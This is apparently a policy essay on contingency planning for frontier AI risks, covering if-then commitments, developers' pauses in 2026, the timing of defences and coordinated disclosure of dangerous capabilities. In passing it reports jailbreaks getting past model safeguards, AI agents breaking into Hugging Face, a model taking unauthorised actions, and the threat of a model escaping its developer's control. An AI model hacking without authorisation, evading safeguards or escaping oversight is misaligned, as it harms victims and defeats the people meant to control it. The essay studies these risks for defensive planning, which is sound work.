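# Contingency Planning for AI Risks That Cannot Be Mitigated in Time

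## When a risk cannot be mitigated in time

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. By autumn GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, came close to Mythos Preview on some of Anthropic's tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working attacks on the Chrome browser's code in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

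Contingency planning for AI risk means deciding in advance what to do when a dangerous ability arrives before adequate protection against it. Governments plan this way for epidemics and power grid failures. Contingency planning deals with cases not covered by ordinary safety work, which tries to make each model safe before its release. The discussion centres on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and on frontier developers, the few companies that build them. The harms considered are mostly large cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, which is when people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own.

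### Tests, thresholds and promises

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Governments run some of these tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used two kinds of exercise: "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and simulated attacks with many stages. One simulation uses a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and no earlier model had ever done so. The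 simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what the model could do to a poorly guarded company but not how it would fare against a well-guarded one.

A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer gives it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and treats that point as an upper limit on its ability. This works only if the testers got the best out of the model and can keep inventing tasks that are hard enough. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, thought such tasks were already running short. Painter's organisation, the nonprofit METR, had spent months building AI research problems that take skilled people a full working day, and models did about as well on them as the people had done after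 two hours. Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

Test results matter for planning when someone has decided beforehand how to respond to them. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, that triggers a stated action. The action is usually a mitigation, a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it and limit who has access. They can also guard its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would have to copy to steal it.

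An if-then commitment ties a capability threshold to the mitigations it requires. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development to make sure they are. The primer's example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release nor keep the model. Both conditions are needed because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse.

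The promise is attractive partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can agree on it. Painter argues that those who think dangerous capabilities are far off have little reason to object, since they expect that no model will reach the threshold and the developer will never have to act. Such promises have become common. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve companies, of which nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development.

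In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some work on its coming model Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* reported that internal tests had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is the higher of the two thresholds in OpenAI's policy, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused the work because its tests could no longer show that Astra was below this threshold, though they had not shown that Astra had crossed it.

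All these arrangements depend on the developer keeping control of its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download, run and alter the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes both the advantages and the risks of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw, and safety researchers can study the model's internals. But the developer can no longer monitor for misuse, ban users or recall the model, and users can often remove the refusal training with little effort.

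### Three ways a mitigation comes too late

In some cases nobody knows of an adequate safeguard. Painter's example is a model that can carry out AI research by itself and might soon improve itself or its successors, so its developer could no longer say with confidence what it cannot do. Painter would then ask for security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the weights, or else for convincing arguments that the developer can control the model or that its aims are sound. In early 2025 Painter thought that such arguments might not yet be technically possible, and noted a debate over how long any company can keep its secrets from a state that wants them. A pause helps only if researchers use the time to find a safeguard that works.

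Mythos Preview presents a different difficulty, because Anthropic knew what safeguards it needed but had not finished them. It wanted to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In April 2026 it still needed to make progress on these safeguards, and it planned to refine them first on a less risky model. Delay is a remedy here because the remaining work is engineering, and the developer can hold the model back until that work is done.

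The delay covers only the developer that accepts it, however, and one company's safeguards may do nothing about rivals, stolen copies or open-weight models. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack in two runs out of ten, though it came with OpenAI's own safeguards. GLM-5.3 is the clearer example. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their comparison calls for some caution. AISI, which has no such stake, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models, including GLM-5.3's predecessor.

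### The timing rule

When safeguards on the models fail, protection has to come from outside defences such as repaired software, vaccines, and laboratories that check orders for dangerous genetic material. Three lengths of time determine whether these defences are ready when people need them.

Warning time, W, is the time from when an evaluation flags a capability until that capability first appears in a frontier model. Diffusion lag, D, is the time from that first appearance until the capability is available to groups outside any developer's safeguards. Lead time, L, is the time from the decision to build a defence until it is in place.

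Let the capability first appear on day zero. The warning then comes at −W and the capability reaches outsiders at D, so W + D separates the two. A defence that begins on the day of the warning needs L, and it arrives too late whenever

L > W + D.

If a defence takes longer to build (L) than the warning before a capability appears (W) plus the delay before outsiders have it (D), work has to start at least L − (W + D) before the warning. For example, if tests flag a capability two months before it appears, outsiders have it four months after it appears, and the defence takes a year to build, work must begin at least six months before the tests flag the capability.

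W is above zero only when a test picks up early signs of a capability, such as a model that can do most of the steps of an attack but not yet all of them. If testers first notice the capability on the day it appears in a frontier model, W is zero. If they notice it later, W is negative, and the undetected period uses up part of D. This can happen because developers do not fully foresee what training will produce. Anthropic attributed the hacking ability of Mythos Preview to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, not to special instruction in hacking. Z.ai wrote in its notes on *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. A test also applies only to the version tested, so plans based on its scores may underestimate a newer version. After publishing its first results on Mythos Preview, AISI received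 a newer version of the model, which did better and became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

D ends when people can use the capability without any developer's safeguards, so a rival's model such as GPT-5.5 does not end it as long as the rival's safeguards hold. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed systems. The length of this gap depends partly on developers' choices. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. This added two weeks to D for any capability that the model was the first to make freely available. Theft of a closed model's weights could reduce D to almost nothing.

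L differs between defences, even against the same threat. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks of private access to Mythos might have been enough for the makers of important software. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years. The two estimates are compatible because L runs until the defence is in place where people need it, and a company can repair its own product long before every hospital and water utility has installed the repair. Biological defences are slower still. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point to vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment, none of which a government can produce in the weeks after a worrying test. L starts only with the decision to build a defence, so it excludes any time officials spend arguing over whether the warning is real.

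The rule fits misuse by outsiders, who have to obtain a capability before they can do harm with it. But loss of control can happen inside the company that built the model, before any release or theft. No diffusion is needed in that case, so D is zero and the condition becomes L > W. If W is also zero, the defence has to exist before the capability does. Testing a model may itself be dangerous. OpenAI's pause on Astra followed a series of loss-of-control incidents, and Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported that the company was also tightening restrictions on how staff could test the model.

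When L exceeds W + D, someone has to pay for a defence before any test has shown that it is needed. Some of that money will go to threats that never arrive, and much of the disagreement over preparation is about who should pay and for which threats.

### What a contingency plan is

A contingency plan specifies who will act, what will trigger the action, and what authority and resources they will have. For a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon, the plan would name the test result that requires the developer to file a report and the agency that receives the report. It would also identify the law that allows the agency to give orders, and the laboratories, stockpiles and money the agency can use to do its own part.

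In April 2026, Anthropic forecast that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. GLM-5.3 proved this correct within five months. But even a correct forecast does not assign officials a task for the day it comes true or give them the power to carry it out. Planners need forecasts to estimate W and D, but they can also prepare for events they think unlikely.

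A developer's safety policy is closer to a plan because it has triggers and actions, but it covers only the company's own models. Painter describes the gap this leaves when a developer believes that others already have dangerous systems, so that pausing its own work would no longer lower the risk and might raise it. An early proposal for such policies would have let the developer continue in this case, provided it notified the authorities, told the public that the danger was now immediate, and pressed for the state to intervene. The government would then have to deal with the problem, so a contingency plan has to set out what it would do.

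Officials who have no plan for such a risk have to improvise. In June 2026 the US government banned access to Mythos less than two weeks after setting up a voluntary review process, then lifted the ban by the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that later surprises will leave governments to choose between cracking down and accepting whatever has happened. They also worry that, without a duty to report, executives who discover a biological capability in their next model might hesitate to tell a government whose reaction they cannot predict, and the time to prepare defences would be lost.

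People hold five different views on what to prepare. Some would rely on developers to stop at their thresholds and on governments to step in where that fails. Others would build defences before a dangerous capability spreads. A third group would preserve the ability to stop AI development, and a fourth would build a general capacity to respond to any kind of crisis. Critics oppose emergency plans as such. These groups disagree about three questions of fact: how much warning tests give and whether anyone uses it, how fast dangerous capabilities reach smaller groups, and how long defences take to build.

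## Developers stop and governments step in

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, and METR, which worked out the first such policies in 2023, want developers to commit to thresholds now and to stop if a model reaches one before its safeguards are ready. This doesn't require settling when AI will become dangerous, which people have argued about for years, mostly from intuition. Governments have to act when one developer's stopping cannot contain the danger.

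Such a promise can do some good long before any model reaches a threshold. Painter argues that a company's leaders otherwise easily come to see the team that builds new models as vital, and security and safety work as merely nice to have. Once a missing safeguard could delay the next product, that work matters more to the business, and Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff as a result. They also start on their safeguards earlier, as the timing rule requires for any defence with a long lead time. Karnofsky expects governments to benefit too, because companies that try out thresholds voluntarily will find the faults in them before a regulator makes the thresholds law.

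### The weapons example

Karnofsky's example of a model that coaches an amateur through making a weapon rests on the hypothesis that a model could replace an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, when a malicious person who follows its advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage.

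In 2024 the best models probably fell short of this, but nobody could tell when a later model would reach it, and nobody had a reliable safeguard. Developers trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users found patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that got around the refusals. Researchers did not know how to prevent jailbreaks without making a model refuse nearly everything.

The commitment therefore has to take effect before a model reaches the tripwire. A developer without adequate protection may not even store a model that has crossed it, so in practice, Karnofsky writes, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first signs that a model was getting close. Developers whose models are nowhere near the tripwire continue as before. Karnofsky does not claim the bargain is always good, since that depends on which weapons count as catastrophic and how much risk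 they pose.

Anthropic put this example into practice in 2025. It could not show that its model Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the company's own weapons threshold, so it treated the model as if it had crossed it and released it with stricter safeguards. These include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and payments to outsiders who find ways round them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to keep protections at least this strong, but doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. The commitment worked for Opus 4 because Anthropic had the safeguards ready when its tests came out uncertain.

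### When a rival goes on

In early 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Painter heard many questions about what a developer should do if its rivals would not stop.

METR's original proposal covered this case with an escape clause. A developer could continue if it alerted the public, told the authorities that the total risk from AI had become intolerable, and pushed for government intervention. Painter suggests that the developer might also demonstrate the dangerous capability to officials directly, and that it should be as frank with its employees as with the public.

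Painter thought it quite likely that competition would press developers to cross their own risk thresholds. The outcome to avoid was a company crossing its threshold while still assuring the public that it had the risk under control. If several companies publicly admitted that competition was driving them past limits they wanted everyone to respect, governments would face a coordination problem, which they may know how to solve. They could use those limits as a draft of the rules.

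Painter left open what governments should do next. A representative of the UK government asked what a company in this position could realistically request. Painter mentioned legislation and "some kind of emergency action" but declined to be more specific, because a government might want to go further than anything companies had volunteered. Painter was also undecided about what would count as pressing for intervention and how much more a company should disclose after invoking the clause.

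It is reasonable not to let companies draft the emergency measures that will bind them, but the official who receives the warning still has no plan and may have no means of acting on one. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints their text and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Both companies might one day have to invoke an escape clause, and their endorsement implies they agree that governments are not ready for that.

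### What the policies now allow

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace of the field, and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

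Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps this division and commits Anthropic to delaying work in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay work until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it must match those safeguards before continuing.

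Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards crosses the line first. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in that case. But it may also proceed on the argument that its models add little to a risk that others already impose. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

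These duties are the closest thing in current policies to METR's escape clause. The main difference is timing. Anthropic describes its advocacy in risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and it does not commit to alerting the authorities when it decides to continue.

The change drew sharp criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from the day of the change, defends it on the grounds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Readers of the essay disagreed over whether if-then commitments had ever meant that a developer would stop alone. One cited the escape clauses and the emphasis on government policy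 in Karnofsky's primer. Another replied that in Karnofsky's wording a developer will delay "if needed", with no exception for when others carry on.

The defence is accurate about the old text, but it also implies that the promise was weaker than many people had thought. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that an honest statement of constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

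An April 2025 clause allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

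Comparison with the other developer is a weak protection when that developer is careless. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 most of the time, so OpenAI could relax its own safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than Z.ai. Protection therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

Google DeepMind's reservation covers its whole framework from the start, whereas OpenAI's exception applies only after a particular event. In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Painter welcomed the candour, because a company that says this openly can tell a government that only the lack of coordination prevents it from adopting the protocols.

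Each of these clauses is defensible for a single company, but together they create a risk, because if the least careful developer relaxes its safety requirements, the others may follow.

### Pausing together

Coordinated pausing is meant to prevent this. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds one would pause the related work and notify the others, which would then pause the same kind of work. Developers would study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. Because its rivals would pause too, a developer that stops would not lose its position to them, which removes the main reason for an escape clause.

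Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers take part voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In another, they sign an agreement, and in a third, they share an auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires them to test and to pause. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as an especially serious obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement, whatever its motive.

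In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably.

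Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs treated the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

The suit challenges public statements, which fall short of even the loosest scheme that Alaga and Schuett described. It may fail, but meanwhile it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause with their rivals. A waiver would remove that concern for the talks it covered. A legal duty to pause would avoid the problem altogether, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

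Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also raises a political objection to letting companies set the pace. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. On this view, a waiver would be the wrong remedy because it would give more freedom to the companies that public rules ought to restrain.

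### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped on their own several times in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the hack. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

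These cases are evidence that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because incidents and staff concerns prompted the pauses. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April was not required by a listed threshold either. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy list thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking. OpenAI paused Astra in August when it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, and that pause fits Karnofsky's model much better.

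On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay. The company would put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. This delay did not follow from a threshold either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

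In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay also proposes legislation to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be an if-then commitment with the force of law, which Karnofsky hoped voluntary commitments would lead to.

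Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, observes that only Anthropic knew the original start date and that only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October of a delay of "more than a month", in the filing for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay really occurred, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic has since begun to give the kind of access that employees have to outside evaluators, who may be able to confirm such claims in future.

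In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay at one company postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate depends on a model's assumptions, but such a small effect is not surprising, because other developers continue training and one of them may reach the dangerous capability first.

Anthropic gets the full six weeks to secure its weights and improve its own model, but hospitals, software makers and vaccine developers get two or three more days before someone has the capability. Those extra days are negligible if their defences take months or years to build.

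### How binding the promises are

Critics doubt that the policies bind even the companies that wrote them. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether each provision of OpenAI's framework demands an action, requests it, or allows the opposite. They found that the framework requests actions but demands none. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations or decide without consulting it. The board may reverse the chief executive's decision but is not required to.

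Some of the study's other findings are weaker. Coggins and colleagues object that OpenAI prioritizes only three kinds of risk, while a standard catalogue has 24 categories. But that catalogue includes unfair discrimination and environmental damage, which a policy on sudden catastrophe could reasonably leave to other rules. They also set a very strict standard for what counts as a demand. They stress that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", and any voluntary policy would fail that test.

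OpenAI did pause work on Astra when its framework called for caution, although nothing compelled it to. This shows that a company can keep such a promise when the resulting delay is limited. It does not refute Coggins and colleagues, who argue that the company's leaders make the decision each time.

The developer also writes the threshold and can change it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and it must also seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic explains that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

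In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI itself. METR measured a narrower kind of progress against a different baseline, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the estimate is close enough that whether the threshold applies depends on its exact wording, which Anthropic controls.

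Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic criticism of the frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five companies' policies as they stood between December 2023 and March 2025. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, but speak only for themselves. They argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, as if the list were complete. No framework requires an estimate of the chance that the developer has overlooked a danger, that a test has missed one, or that the safeguards will fail. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimated probability of catastrophic failure and the probability at which it would halt.

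Anthropic's newer policy addresses part of this criticism. In its risk reports, the company must assess the overall level of risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as bad. It does not have to give a probability. Amodei objects to describing AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", arguing that developers' choices change the odds. Collman and colleagues can accept that and still ask a company to estimate the odds given the choices it has made, since engineers routinely estimate the failure rate of a particular design.

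Their most practical complaint is about money. An early version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause training. Anthropic was the only one of the five to make such a commitment, but it later removed it, and version 3.4 does not restore it. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and in its October filing it warned them that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

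## Build defences before the capability spreads

Some researchers expect dangerous capabilities to spread within months or years whether or not any developer pauses, and they want to use the time before then to make society harder to hurt.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes this case against people who want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. She accepts most of their premises: AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a biological weapon, someone will try, and nobody can yet reliably prevent it. But she thinks a permanent restriction on access would fail and would seriously damage people's freedom.

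### Why restrictions wear out

Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. The computing to train it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

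Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A rule about a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, therefore has to cover more people every year, while only the few companies with the largest data centres need to be covered by a rule about frontier models.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for controlling a dangerous technology. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that control took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary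 soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and freely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She would extend the buffer at both ends. Better forecasts of particular capabilities would start it sooner (a larger W in the timing rule), and modest delays to open releases would end it later (a larger D). When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, some turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

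Much of what Toner would do before the capability spreads does not involve AI. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, stockpile protective equipment, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Software makers could build the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive products before attackers get hold of them. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers these measures as a sketch.

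Defenders need such a programme even if they always have a better model than the attackers. Toner thinks a better model can protect them to some extent in some cases. But people still have to install the repair after a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, and stock warehouses with masks.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. If several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also leaves out loss of control. People have long adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

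### From a capability to a harm

To look for defences systematically, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Refusal training and limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation measures are designed on the assumption that the capability will exist and spread. They act on the remaining three steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

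An attack on a hospital shows how this works. A developer trains a model that is good at writing persuasive messages and finding weaknesses in networks (development), and within months anyone can download a model nearly as good (diffusion). A criminal gang uses it to write to hundreds of the hospital's staff, tailoring each message to the recipient's job and colleagues (use). One employee types a password into a fake login page, and the gang gets into the patient records (initial harm). The gang locks the records and demands money. The hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere, and some patients die (impact).

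The original developer's safeguards do not help once the gang has downloaded another company's weights. The hospital can still avoid some attacks by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and governments can deter other attacks by agreeing to pursue gangs across borders.

When the messages arrive, defence depends on whether employees recognise them and on how much a single password unlocks. If only a few people can open the full records, and only with a colleague's approval, one mistake does much less damage. If the gang gets in anyway, the hospital needs copies of its records that the gang cannot reach, and staff who have practised working without the network. The hospital has to prepare both before the attack, even though they help only afterwards.

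The expected damage is roughly

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success,

and avoidance, defence and remedy each reduce one of these factors. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a region's hospitals face 100 serious attempts a year, that 2 per cent succeed and that each success costs $5 million. The yearly loss is $10 million. If AI multiplies the attempts by ten and doubles the success rate, the loss rises to $200 million. Halving all three factors then brings it down to $25 million. That is an eighth of what it would have been, though still two and a half times the loss before AI. No single measure has to be very good, so long as they do not all fail for the same reason.

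Adaptation also interferes less with beneficial uses. Removing virology knowledge from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and medical researchers, whereas backing up a hospital's records inconveniences nobody. The disadvantage is that the hospital has to pay for protection against a risk that AI developers created.

Unlike Toner, Bernardi and colleagues apply their approach to loss of control. They consider a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems prove trustworthy, or require a person to approve certain decisions. Such rules have time to work if control is lost over years, but they would do little against a model that escapes from its developer's computers before anyone outside knows it exists.

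### How defenders would find out

Hospitals and software makers cannot prepare for a capability until someone tells them about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) describes a system for warning them, designed after interviews with 66 experts. The system covers capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety, many of which are also useful for defence. It is modelled on a custom in cybersecurity, where a person who discovers a software flaw reports it privately so that the maker can fix it before the public hears of it.

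The system has three roles. Finders discover the capability and report it to a coordinator. Finders may be the developer's own testers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government scientists. The coordinator, preferably a government office, decides how serious each report is and passes the important ones to defenders. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, such as government agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers or firms that make DNA to order.

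O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find and repair flaws in one infrastructure sector after another. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

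Project Glasswing followed part of this plan, but Anthropic was both finder and coordinator, and GLM-5.3 arrived within five months rather than the year allowed in the scenario.

The scheme buys time only if attackers do not yet know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Secrecy is therefore valuable, but it limits how many defenders the coordinator can warn. The coordinator can brief a dozen software companies in confidence but can hardly brief every hospital without the news getting out, so it has to start with the defenders whose repairs protect the most people.

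People who discover dangerous capabilities also have reasons to keep quiet. Companies worry that officials will leak their trade secrets, and many outside evaluators have signed non-disclosure agreements. A researcher might have to commit a crime to confirm a result, for example by making an illegal drug to show that a model's recipe works. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted legal protection for people who report their findings.

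They built their proposal around a 2023 executive order that required companies to report certain test results to the US government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would bring back some reporting. Developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026). These reports would help protect a hospital only if the department passed the warning on to it.

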